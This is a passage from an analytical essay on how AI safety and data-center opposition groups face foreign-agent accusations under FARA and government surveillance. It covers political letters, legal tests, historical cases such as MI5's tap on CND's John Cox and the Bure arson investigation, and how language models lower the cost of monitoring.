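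Moscow liked the idea of a freeze, which would have kept new American missiles out of Western Europe. Soviet officials approached activists, and the Communist Party USA helped plan the New York march. Reagan therefore had good evidence that the Soviets shared the movement's aims and some evidence that they were trying to join in, but none that they controlled it. In a report released in March 1983, the FBI said it did not believe that the Soviets dominated the freeze movement or directly controlled it. The Bureau had spent decades looking for Communists behind American protest and was unlikely to have overlooked them here. By then, voters had approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the November 1982 ballot, and KGB influence is unlikely to explain that support.

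The Indian case had worse consequences. In June 2014 the press obtained a report by the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, on foreign-funded groups that opposed nuclear plants, coal mines and genetically modified crops. The Bureau called Greenpeace a threat to national economic security and estimated that such campaigns cut India's growth by 2 to 3 percentage points a year. The economy was growing by about 5% a year at the time, so the Bureau was claiming that activists eliminated roughly a third of the growth India would otherwise have had. That is very hard to believe, given that the country also had power shortages, slow courts and banks full of bad loans.

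The officers were right that Greenpeace India took foreign money, although the group said that most of its income came from Indians. Their claim of harm rested on a number that nobody outside the agency could check. The government acted on the claim anyway and held up the group's foreign funds. In January 2015 officials stopped one of its campaigners, Priya Pillai, from flying to London to speak to British members of Parliament about a coal project. The Delhi High Court ruled against the government over both the withheld funds and the blocked trip.

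Despite those rulings, Greenpeace India lost its foreign funding. Indian nonprofits need a government licence to accept money from abroad, and the government cancelled the group's licence in September 2015. That year it also cancelled the licences of almost 9,000 other organizations. The official reason was that they had not filed their annual returns, which was probably true of many of them. Under a licensing system, a government that suspects foreign control does not have to prove it, because it can cancel a licence over missing paperwork.

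Jason Kenney, the premier of Alberta, Canada's main oil province, had long argued that American foundations were paying to keep the province's oil in the ground. In July 2019 his government set up a public inquiry to investigate foreign-funded campaigns against the oil industry. The inquiry's commissioner, the accountant Steve Allan, reported in October 2021, after several extensions and at a cost of about C$3.5 million.

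Allan's accountants found that about C$1.28 billion in foreign money had gone to environmental work in Canada between 2003 and 2019. They could tie only about C$54 million of this (about 4%) to campaigns against Alberta's oil and gas, or a little over C$3 million a year. Allan found no wrongdoing and wrote that the campaigners had exercised their right to free speech. He also would not say that the campaigns alone had caused any project to be delayed or cancelled. Kenney was right that foreigners were paying for some of the opposition, but the sums were small beside the oil industry's resources.

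### How the accusation reached AI

An AI safety organization was among the first to face this accusation. In a November 2024 letter, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Centre and the British government's AI Safety Institute were about to host a conference in San Francisco on safety frameworks for advanced AI. Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department.

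Cruz's evidence was mostly public. The Centre had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and met policymakers in Washington. Its leaders lived in Britain, and he described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office." This shows that a foreign organization did political work in the United States, which a disclosure law can fairly cover. But a joint conference and some "research collaborations" are weak evidence that Britain was directing the Centre. Cruz also warned that foreign rules would put America behind China, so he was accusing an organization from one of America's closest allies of helping a rival.

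The next accusation, about data centers, came in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). In it, Sam Lyman described three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of nonprofits funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires. The institute advocates for bitcoin and more American computing infrastructure, and Lyman used to run public policy at Riot Platforms, which does business in both. These interests are a reason to check his claims, some of which hold up.

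China's English-language state broadcaster, CGTN, did run a video in October 2025 blaming data centers for higher American energy prices, and Russia's state broadcaster, RT, promoted campaigns to ban them in four states. Lyman points out that Beijing was meanwhile paying up to half the energy costs of its own data centers. He doesn't show how many Americans saw the Chinese or Russian coverage, and his figures suggest the opposition also has other causes. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, and residents there can judge data centers from their own experience.

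Lyman's best evidence concerns Singham, an American who made his fortune in technology and lives in Shanghai. He cites a Fox News review that found Singham put about $278 million into six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups in the network shared staff, offices and articles, and that their output closely followed Chinese government positions. The network also supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that campaigns against data centers. In an earlier letter, Senator Tom Cotton noted that CodePink had reportedly changed its positions on China after the money started arriving. Such a change is much better evidence of influence than shared aims, but it has another possible explanation, since CodePink's co-founder is married to Singham.

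The claims go beyond the evidence when they link Singham to the Chinese government. Lyman's source is a 2024 chargesheet in which the Delhi Police, investigating an Indian news site that Singham had funded, named China as the "ultimate paymaster." A chargesheet is an unproven police accusation, but Lyman's conclusion describes the Chinese origin of the money as "judicially identified." Three weeks later, Cotton wrote in a letter to the US attorney general that "various investigations have found" the same thing.

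Lyman's third channel seems very similar to the Alberta case. He writes that six foreign-linked charitable vehicles have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. But he cites only $39 million, about 2% as much, for 12 groups that oppose data centers, and that includes everything foreign donors gave those groups, whether or not the groups spent it opposing data centers. The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish, and nothing in those figures ties them to Beijing. Lyman leaves open whether his three channels coordinate with one another.

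Lyman's report discusses AI safety mainly through an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April 2026 on "the existential threat of AI." Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor who also advises China's State Council. Lyman is right that Xue is more than an ordinary academic, and an audience should know about his advisory post. But Lyman also says that Xue gave an interview to CGTN "less than three months" before the event, when he gave it fourteen months before. More importantly, anyone who wants an AI agreement that binds China will have to talk to people like Xue. Lyman concedes in his opening paragraph that the American and Chinese governments may one day need to negotiate over AI safety.

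Members of Congress soon took up his report. In early June, according to Klippenstein, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers. On June 10 the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), relying heavily on Lyman, asked the Justice Department for a "full investigation." Cotton accepted that Americans had valid worries about energy costs and complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in the Singham network under FARA.

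Senators had been asking the Justice Department since 2023 to investigate Singham's groups, and the House Ways and Means Committee wrote to several of them before it subpoenaed The People's Forum. In late June 2026 Fox News reported that a grand jury was looking into Singham's funding. Some of these inquiries may well be justified. The amounts are large, the network's links to Chinese state media are documented, and a grand jury can obtain the bank records and messages that would show whether anyone in Beijing gave instructions. But the allegations have concerned the war in Gaza, immigration raids and Cuba as well as AI, so opposing data centers is a small part of what the network does, and the network's share of all opposition to data centers is even smaller.

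On July 21, Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans made the broadest request (Office of Representative Lance Gooden, 2026). They asked the Justice Department to examine whether "any organizations" that lobby or campaign on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. Taken literally, this would cover AI safety groups that want tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Justice Department would then be checking these groups for Chinese influence even though Beijing opposes the limits they want.

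Trump made the same leap in September. Besides his post about traitors, he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for their neighborhood are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause." He grouped the two concerns together, though many AI safety researchers don't object to living near a data center and many people who live near one have never thought about human extinction. In a later post, he said the government would look for "BAD" through the criminal and civil justice system.

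On September 16, two days after the first of these posts, the Justice Department issued a public notice on the liability of unregistered foreign agents. Aaron and Hickey (2026) treated it as an unusual step in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* The law firm Wiley quotes part of the notice in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Officials wrote that anyone who acts "as an agent" for a foreign government or another foreign principal has to disclose the relationship. They also warned of foreign governments that use "covert funding, or other deceptive activities" to influence public debate illegally. These statements describe the law accurately, though in ominous terms.

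Other phrases caused more alarm. Klippenstein quotes a warning about people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power," even at "public demonstrations." He took this to mean that anyone whose protest serves a foreign goal must notify the government or face arrest, and he thought the targets were AI's critics. The People's Forum thought they were opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba, as it argued in *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), a statement on the website of another activist group, Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement. The officials had named no cause. Neither reading accounts for the words "as an agent," without which the notice would threaten a great many people. But a protester who hears about the notice secondhand is unlikely to know about this limit, and may stay home.

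| Accusation | Whom it concerns | Does it reach AI safety groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's letter, November 2024 | A British research nonprofit | Yes, directly |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute, May 2026 | Data center opponents and their funders | Only through a panel on AI risk |
| House committee and Cotton letters, June 2026 | Data center opponents | No |
| Gooden's letter, July 2026 | Groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls | Yes, if read literally |
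| Trump's posts, September 2026 | Critics of data centers and people who fear AI catastrophe | Yes, but none by name |
| Justice Department notice, September 2026 | Anyone acting as a foreign agent | Only if they meet the legal test |

Most of the pressure so far has therefore fallen on people who oppose data centers. This offers AI safety groups only limited reassurance. Officials who believe China is behind the opposition to AI have little reason to distinguish them from opponents of data centers, and some AI safety groups take money from the same kind of foreign foundation.

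### A real Chinese operation, and how few people noticed

On the day of Cotton's letter, OpenAI published a report on influence operations linked to China that targeted the American debate about AI. OpenAI had found a real operation, but also found that it achieved no meaningful reach, meaning that hardly any real people engaged with the posts. Gooden and his colleagues cited the report at the top of their letter as grounds for concern and left out that finding about reach.

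OpenAI is more believable here than most companies would be, because it needs data centers and would have benefited from finding that China had stirred up the opposition. However, it can only see how people use its own models, so it would miss a Chinese team that used a Chinese model. Independent researchers have also found that domestic voices lead the debate. That fits the polls better than a foreign plot does, since most Americans oppose having a data center nearby and no known influence operation has ever moved opinion on that scale.

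China has an interest in slower American AI and has acted on it, and Singham's money deserves the scrutiny it is getting. There is far less reason to think China has had much effect, and none of these letters or reports contains evidence that China controls an AI safety organization.

### What the foreign agents law asks

Congress passed FARA in 1938 in response to Nazi propaganda. Legislators hoped a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage it, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The law requires people who do certain kinds of work for foreigners to disclose it, but does not forbid working for them.

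A person or group must register if it acts as an agent of a foreign principal, or otherwise at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of one, and does political work in the United States for that principal or in its interests. Political work includes trying to influence officials or any part of the public on US policy, so nearly everything a policy group does would count. Public relations work and raising money for the principal also count.

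"Foreign principal" is also broader than it sounds. The Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes any organization set up under foreign law and any person outside the United States, except US citizens whose permanent home is in the United States. A British foundation qualifies, and Singham, a US citizen who lives in Shanghai, probably does too. A prosecutor could bring a case about his directions to his groups without proving any link to Beijing.

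The argument is therefore nearly always about whether a group is a foreign principal's agent. Cruz made this part of the law look easier to meet than it is by quoting it as covering organizations that a foreign principal has "financed, or subsidized in whole or in major part." In the statute, those words describe a go-between. If a foreign principal pays for most of organization A, and A then directs organization B to lobby, B may be an agent. Foreign funding alone doesn't make a group an agent. C-Fam quotes Human Rights Watch making the same point, that American law does not treat foreign funding as foreign direction or control.

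"Request" is the vaguest word in the test. A federal appeals court said in 1982 that it falls somewhere between a command and a plea, and that a looser meaning would cover people Congress did not intend to include. Sharing a foreign group's aims is not enough to meet the test. In 1951 the Justice Department indicted W. E. B. Du Bois, the 82-year-old sociologist and civil rights leader, and other officers of a group that sought a ban on nuclear weapons. The group had circulated a petition that came from a Soviet-backed peace organization in Europe. Du Bois spent most of a year under indictment before the judge acquitted him and the other officers, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that they acted on that organization's behalf.

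Three exemptions matter most to AI safety groups:

- People who do only academic or scientific work need not register. Cruz was right that this fails once a group engages in political activity, so it protects a research institute much better than a policy group.
- Work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest is exempt under section 613(d)(2), often called the commercial exemption. Many nonprofits rely on it.
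- Someone who registers as a lobbyist for a private foreign client under the ordinary lobbying law can skip FARA, provided that no foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.

The commercial exemption has become less dependable. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025) describes advisory opinions in which Justice Department officials read the exemption more narrowly than before. Venable, a law and lobbying firm, found these opinions on the department's website, where they were not listed with the others. The department will probably also issue a new rule. In August 2026, officials said they were considering one that would adopt "many, but not all" of the changes proposed in January 2025, and they expected to widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations*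 (2026). The 2025 proposal would have made clear that the commercial exemption also covers nonprofits. Meredith McCoy, a partner at Venable, told Politico she wouldn't be surprised if the final rule gave nonprofits less room (excerpted in Venable's *Meredith McCoy Discusses FARA Enforcement and Nonprofit Implications with Politico*, 2026).

FARA enforcement has swung back and forth. In 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general suggested that it was too lax, and prosecutors have since brought several dozen criminal FARA charges (Covington's *FARA* (2026)). In early 2025 Attorney General Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. NSPM-7 later directed investigators to consider FARA charges against nonprofits and Americans with close foreign ties (Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026)). But in October 2026, a month after its warning to the public,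 the department halted one of its best-known cases, against a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in exchange for expensive gifts (Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*). This record gives an AI safety group little basis for predicting how prosecutors would treat it.

### Two British grants

Suppose a US safety group receives an unrestricted grant from a British foundation and lobbies Congress for stricter testing of AI models. The foundation is a foreign principal, and the lobbying is political work. But the foundation asked for nothing in particular and gave the money because it liked what the group was already doing and wanted more of it. Because the group isn't acting at the foundation's order or request, or under its direction or control, it is not an agent and doesn't need an exemption.

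The size of the grant does not change the legal test, but if the foundation provides 80% of the budget, a suspicious investigator will look harder for instructions and may find some in documents the group has forgotten. A grant agreement might promise "support for" a named bill, or a program officer might have asked the director by email to meet a certain senator. The money could also arrive through an American regranting organization, which passes on money from large donors. If the British foundation provides most of the regranter's money and the regranter asks the group to lobby, the clause about go-betweens could apply.

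Suppose the foundation edits the testimony that the group's director will give to a Senate committee. If its staff correct a date and suggest a clearer sentence, the group can still reasonably say the testimony is its own. If they ask for a new paragraph endorsing a treaty and the director adds it, she has put a foreign principal's policy request before Congress. If the foundation must approve the text before she delivers it, that looks like control, and the group should talk to a FARA lawyer before the hearing.

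The exemptions may not cover her. Testimony meant to change policy is political, so the academic exemption does not apply. The commercial exemption would depend on whether the testimony mainly served a foreign interest, and the Justice Department's view on that is shifting. Registering as a lobbyist doesn't help much if she only testifies, because the lobbying law does not count testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact. The simplest solution is for the foundation to stop editing.

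If the group has to register, it must file within ten days, report its activities for the foundation every six months, and label the material it distributes on the foundation's behalf, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century*. Willfully failing to register is punishable by up to five years in prison. Being known as a registered foreign agent would hurt most groups more than the paperwork, since few Senate offices want advice from one.

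An American evaluator that tests models for Britain's AI Security Institute has a foreign government as its client. Another law, section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without first notifying the attorney general. Cases under this law usually involve something close to spying, and it exempts legal commercial transactions, so an ordinary testing contract is probably safe. It would be less safe if the institute also asked the evaluator to pass on what it heard from people inside American AI companies.

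Some members of Congress want foreign funding to trigger more legal requirements. A bill introduced in 2025, the FRONT Act, would make certain tax-exempt groups register under FARA if they receive money from a "foreign country of concern," according to *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, another Wiley alert. It would label a group a foreign agent even if the donor had never asked it for anything. A separate bill from Gooden would only require think tanks and nonprofits to disclose large gifts from foreign governments and parties (Office of Representative Lance Gooden). People could then see who is paying and judge for themselves, and a group with a good disclosure policy would have little to fear.

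## Monitoring of phones, messages and public posts

An agency that suspects a movement of violence or foreign ties usually starts with public information. If a group campaigns openly, the agency may learn most of what it wants to know from the group's website and public meetings. Agencies in the United States generally need a stronger reason to use methods that reveal more. But the rules have large gaps, because they depend on who holds the information as well as how private it is.

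| Method | What it yields | Usual legal step in the US | A European contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and meetings | Opinions, contacts, announced plans | None beyond the agency's own rules | EU police may process data on political opinions only where strictly necessary |
| Purchased data | Location history, habits, addresses | Usually none, since the agency pays | EU privacy law limits what brokers may collect and sell |
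| Face and license plate recognition | Names of people who were at a place | Usually none, though some states and cities restrict it | The EU bans most live face recognition by police in public places |
| Metadata from phone and internet companies | Who contacted whom, when and from where | A subpoena or court order; a warrant for long location histories | EU police need prior approval from a court or independent body |
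| Message content | What people said | A warrant, with looser rules for foreign intelligence | In Britain a minister signs the warrant and a judge must approve it |
| Seized devices | Years of messages, photos and contacts | A warrant, but usually not at the border | In France, refusing to unlock a phone can be a crime |
| Spyware | Everything on the phone, plus its camera and microphone | A warrant in a criminal case | Italian intelligence used it on activists who rescue migrants at sea |

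### What an agency can get without a warrant

Police investigated people over their public statements long before social media. In 1981 Madeleine Haigh, a supporter of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), wrote to her local newspaper to complain about the cancellation of an anti-nuclear event. Two policemen then visited her, pretending to investigate a mail-order fraud. It took her 18 months to get the chief constable to admit that Special Branch, the police's political intelligence arm, had been involved. *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher, 2016) quotes his later defense, "Unless you inquire, you don't find out," which is true but would justify inquiring into anyone.

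Today agencies can also buy information, such as people's locations, from data brokers who get it from phone apps. Restore the Fourth's *AI Makes Surveillance Simple*, a briefing from an American privacy group, traces the legal basis for these purchases to two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s, which held that people lose constitutional protection for records they voluntarily give to a company. In 2018 the Court made an exception by requiring a warrant when police demand a week or more of location records from a phone company. Agencies have continued to buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in 2024 to ban purchases of data that would otherwise need a warrant, but the bill did not become law.

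Agents can use cameras to identify people who never posted anything. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, a therapist in Portland, Maine, stopped for a few minutes to watch immigration agents from a distance, and saw one of them photograph another observer's license plate. Hours later a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security phoned Pantos's spouse, who owned the car Pantos had been driving, and warned that people who did "that type of thing" were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. Two months later a border officer asked the spouse to describe that car, although the couple were traveling in a different one.

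The department would not comment on the couple's account and says it has no database of domestic terrorists. For *ICE denies having a protester database*, Joffe-Block (2026) obtained a letter to Congress from Todd Lyons, then acting head of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Lyons also denied that there was a protester database, but he wrote that ICE keeps information from encounters with people it does not arrest. These statements can all be true, because an officer doesn't need a separate list of protesters if he can find the same people by searching an ordinary database for their names.

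In France, the government created a file of personal data on the security of nuclear sites in 2024. It did so by public decree, so opponents of nuclear power knew about the file and could challenge it before the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025). In August 2026, the Tribunal administratif de Nancy (2026) reviewed police orders for an anti-nuclear festival of talks, films and shows, and allowed surveillance cameras on drones and a helicopter.

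### Metadata, content and devices

Metadata can reveal a relationship even when investigators don't know what was said. If an AI company employee calls a model evaluator several times in the week before a leak, an investigator can guess who the source was without a recording of the calls. The FBI can get some of these records with a national security letter, a demand it issues without a judge's approval.

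Phone metadata doesn't always help police. According to Extinction Rebellion France, police arrested nobody at one of its actions but investigated it afterwards. They checked the suspects' phone locations without success, but they also had evidence from news footage, security cameras, bags left at the scene, tax records and a suspect's employer. They carried out four searches more than a year after the action, and a trial followed.

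Agents must show a judge probable cause and explain why ordinary methods won't work before they can listen to calls in an American criminal case. But under a foreign intelligence law known as Section 702, the government collects the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. FBI agents can then search those messages for an American's name if they write a justification and a supervisor or lawyer approves it. An AI safety group with colleagues in London or Beijing therefore has less protection than one whose contacts are all in California.

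A seized phone usually reveals more than a wiretap, because it holds years of old conversations. Spyware gives access to the same material while the owner is still using the phone. Extinction Rebellion France's *Quels sont les moyens techniques de surveillance numérique* reports that France was in the last stages of buying the spyware Pegasus in 2020 before dropping the plan. Spyware is expensive, and careless use exposes its makers' secrets, so most activists are unlikely to be targeted with it.

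### The tap on John Cox

CND wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whether or not other countries did. By 1983 it had become a serious political problem for Margaret Thatcher's government, because the opposition Labour Party had adopted its main demand and an election was coming.

MI5 treated CND as a subversive organization until the 1970s, when Communists no longer dominated its leadership. After that, MI5 was supposed to study only CND's Communist and other far-left members. Cathy Massiter, the officer in charge of this work from 1981, thought that was legitimate. But Whitehall wanted to know about CND in general, and CND grew from about half her workload to all of it. In a television program transcribed in The Guardian's *The spymasters who broke their own rules* (1985), she blamed this on political pressure.

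Early in 1983 Massiter heard that MI5's deputy head would look favorably on a request to tap the phone of a Communist in CND. She chose John Cox, a vice-president who had belonged to the Communist Party for thirty years. He also lived in Wales, so he had to phone headquarters often.

Under the government's published rules, a minister could approve such a tap only with reasonable cause to believe that major subversive activity was already happening. Massiter swore that MI5 had "absolutely no evidence" of this, in an affidavit set out in the Queen's Bench Division case *Regina v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Ruddock* (1987). Her application stated only that Cox was a prominent CND member and a longtime Communist, and that MI5 wanted to find out whether the party was secretly manipulating the campaign. MI5 delayed the tap until after the June election because it would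 have looked bad if discovered. The Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, signed the warrant in August.

The tap produced "very little information that we did not already have" about Cox. Massiter had thought he worked for CND because he believed in it, and nothing she heard changed her mind. But Cox talked regularly to CND's chair, Joan Ruddock, and its general secretary, Bruce Kent, so MI5 learned their views on a wide range of subjects without needing a warrant for either of them.

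MI5 also wrote a report on the left-wing connections of CND's leaders for a Defence Ministry unit that Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, had set up to counter the campaign. That spring, Heseltine sent Conservative election candidates a letter with details of such connections. Massiter thought MI5 should not help one party against another, and she was surely right. But she said the report contained no classified material, and the tap began too late to have contributed to Heseltine's letter.

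After Massiter went public in 1985, Thatcher asked Lord Bridge, the judge who already monitored phone taps, to examine the warrants. He found that all of them had met the rules. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, shows that Bridge looked only at authorized taps. Brittan himself investigated the allegations about MI5's other surveillance and cleared the agency. Robert Maclennan, an opposition MP, objected in Parliament that nobody could have looked into the matter properly in a weekend.

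Cox, Ruddock and Kent went to court, where the government refused to confirm or deny that it had tapped anyone. The judge heard the case anyway. He also ruled that Cox was entitled to expect ministers to follow their own published rules, which was a useful precedent. But he dismissed the claim because he thought a reasonable minister could have made Brittan's decision. Ruddock and Kent could not bring a claim because the warrant named only Cox.

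Parliament passed Britain's first comprehensive law on phone tapping that same year, with penalties for unauthorized taps and a tribunal for complaints. James Malone, who had taken Britain to the European Court of Human Rights over a police tap, did more to bring about the law than CND did.

### The investigation at Bure

The French case began with a serious crime. The state wants to bury its most radioactive waste 500 meters under the countryside near Bure, a village in eastern France. Early on June 21, 2017, a few people broke away from a group of about forty protesters and entered a hotel where staff of the national waste agency often stayed. They smashed windows, poured gasoline and lit it. Thirteen guests were staying there, and the cook put out the fire.

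An investigating judge took on the case the next month. He later expanded it to include a demonstration that August at which protesters had clashed with police, and then damage to one of the waste agency's buildings. Investigators tapped 29 people and recorded more than 85,000 conversations and messages. They carried out 25 searches, including one of a defense lawyer, and compiled a file of 20,164 pages. In *Après une enquête démesurée, sept antinucléaires en procès à Bar-le-Duc*, Cholez (2021) put the cost at nearly a million euros.

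She also said the recordings equaled sixteen years of conversation. The figure probably adds up the time each line was under surveillance. It can't be talking time, since the average call or message would then have lasted over an hour and a half.

The investigators never found out who set the fire. In April 2021 the judge dropped that part of the case, along with the part about damage to the building. Seven people went on trial in June, mainly over the demonstration. The charges included complicity in possessing explosives, meaning fireworks that protesters had used against police, and *association de malfaiteurs*, a conspiracy offense that carries five to ten years in prison. Cholez wrote that prosecutors were left with only an undeclared protest, which understates these charges.

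The conspiracy charge helps explain why the surveillance spread so far. Police need to know who was at the hotel to prove arson, but to prove a conspiracy they want to know who knew whom and who helped with what, so nearly every call between activists could be relevant. A legal support group complained that lending a car or helping to buy cloth before a march had become grounds for suspicion.

The case lasted eight years. The last three defendants were acquitted on June 5, 2025, an opposition deputy told ministers in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet d’enfouissement des déchets nucléaires à Bure*. Ground News' *Radioactive Waste Storage* (2025) identifies the court as the Nancy court of appeal. The police were right to investigate a fire that could have killed people, but collecting 85,000 conversations and messages without finding the arsonists is much harder to justify.

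### What language models change

Both operations took a great deal of work. A French officer who spent three minutes on each of the 85,000 conversations and messages would have needed 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Software can now transcribe that much speech and summarize it by person and topic, probably for less than the officer's monthly salary.

In 1983 Special Branch officers produced a 33-page appendix on one CND march, listing placards and hundreds of participating groups, including the Royal Court Theatre and the West Oxford Woodcraft Folk. An AI model could compile a similar list from photographs in minutes, though such a list may not be worth having. Special Branch had predicted 50,000 to 70,000 marchers. CND's forecast of up to 200,000 was closer to the actual turnout, which was more than 200,000.

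In *The AI Security Landscape*, Guariglia (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that many protections had rested on "the high cost of surveillance." He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes government use of generative AI for mass surveillance. His point about cost is sound whether or not one shares that position. A police chief with five analysts used to have to choose which groups to monitor, and would rarely have chosen a small policy institute. With language models, the chief can get a summary of every group in the state each morning.

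Some evidence suggests that American agencies are moving this way. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory of its AI uses, which Restore the Fourth cites, includes a tool for "Data Synthesis, Sentiment, Filtering, and Location Linking." The name suggests that the tool sorts people's statements by mood and connects them to places, but the name doesn't indicate whom the department uses it on.

Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, also describes how an FBI agent might misuse a language model. The agent opens an assessment, which requires no factual basis, and asks the model to summarize a person's posts, protests, donations and foreign contacts. The summary supplies the "information or allegation" he needs for a preliminary investigation. A more detailed summary justifies a full investigation, and the foreign contacts justify a search of messages collected under Section 702. Nobody has documented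 such a case, but the scenario shows a real weakness in rules that set a low factual threshold. Those rules worked partly because collecting even a few suspicious-looking facts took effort, and a model can easily collect them about almost anyone.

AI models could also help police do their job properly. A model can search a million posts for specific threats and, if asked, could look for evidence that a suspicion is wrong. But officers still have to check what it finds, and when they are busy they will be tempted to trust its summaries instead.

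### Whether surveillance silences people

Pantos was too frightened to observe immigration agents again. Many activists tell similar stories, but it is hard to measure how common this chilling effect is because people who stay silent leave little evidence.

The best-known attempt is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on an enormous scale. Penney compared monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as those on al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the news. Traffic had been rising, but it then fell by roughly 20 to 30% and did not soon recover. Traffic to less sensitive articles did not fall in the same way.

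The timing fits a chilling effect, but other events could have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 must have sent many readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the later decline may just be fading interest. Economist Catherine Tucker and privacy campaigner Alex Marthews studied Google searches in several countries around the same date. They also found a decline in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government, but it was only a few percent. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

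Experiments deal better with the problem of timing. In a study published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might be monitoring them online. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mainly affected people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, especially those who considered surveillance justified. The sample was small to divide into such groups, and the study measured only what people said they would do with an invented post.

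None of these studies measured whether people leave an advocacy group, though interviews come closer to doing so. In interviews reported by Daragh Murray and colleagues in 2024, activists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe said they censored themselves and found it harder to organize. But those governments treat opponents more harshly than most Western ones do, and interviews can't show how many people would have stayed away even without surveillance.

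People have to know about surveillance before it can scare them, as the two anti-nuclear movements illustrate. CND held the largest march in its history two months after MI5 began listening to Cox. At Bure, police patrolled day and night and searched homes, and Cholez reported that many activists left. Fear explains only some of these departures, because court orders restricting where activists could go forced some of them to leave. *Embuer l’État*, an ethnographic study of the area, reports that those who remained spent much of their effort hiding information from the state.

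The people most easily frightened by surveillance may also be the most useful to an AI safety organization. An engineer who quietly tells an evaluator about a dangerous test result risks much more than a volunteer who hands out leaflets, because the engineer could lose a job or a security clearance.

### What encryption leaves exposed

End-to-end encryption would have defeated the tap on Cox. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. Anyone who taps the line gets gibberish, and so does an agency that serves a warrant on the company running the service. Signal, an app popular with activists, also keeps almost no records of who talks to whom.

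End-to-end encryption doesn't stop someone holding an unlocked phone from reading the messages on it. Some apps also save backups that the cloud provider can read, and many keep more metadata than Signal does. Even with Signal, a phone company can see that a customer is using the app, and the phone keeps its own list of calls. A 2026 indictment of activists in Minnesota who opposed immigration raids mentions "approximately 20 connected Signal calls" between two of them. *How Did the Feds Get into Anti-ICE Activists' Signal Messages?* infers that investigators probably had full access to some of the defendants' phones.

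An agency can also read a group chat by getting someone into it. In August 2025 the FBI and the New York police wrote a two-page report that quoted a Signal chat among volunteers who watch public hearings in three Manhattan immigration courts. CAIR-NY, a Muslim civil rights group, said the quoted messages were about getting into courtrooms and filming officers' badges and vehicles. The report called the volunteers "anarchist violent extremist actors." It went to other law enforcement agencies, according to The New Republic's *FBI Caught Spying on Signal Group Chat of Immigration Activists*.

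The FBI obtained messages from immigration activists' Signal group chat, probably through a person in the chat rather than a failure of the app. amNewYork's *Deeply troubling* reports that the FBI credited "a sensitive source with excellent access," although The Independent's *FBI hacked into Signal group chats of immigration activists* describes the access as hacking. The chat was part of a wider investigation, so the FBI may have had other reasons for its interest, but nothing in the reported messages is violent. The case is particularly relevant to AI safety groups because a police department involved in it later produced the intelligence report that warned of "paranoid views regarding AI," according to WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*.

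This also happened outside New York. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Homeland Security infiltrated group chats in Minnesota and obtained the financial records of left-leaning organizations that nobody had accused of a crime.

The risk grows quickly with the size of a chat. If each of *n* members independently has a chance *p* of passing messages to the police, willingly or through a seized phone, then:

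chance that the chat is exposed = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a chat of 10 people has about a 10% chance of exposure, and a chat of 200 has about an 87% chance. In reality, members' chances of exposing a chat are not independent, and nobody knows the true value of *p*, but a large chat is clearly a poor place for secrets. Encryption would make almost no difference on a server that anyone can join, like PauseAI's. American agencies also generally don't need a warrant to read messages that a member chooses to share with them, because courts have long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the person will tell the police.

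## Informants and undercover officers inside movements

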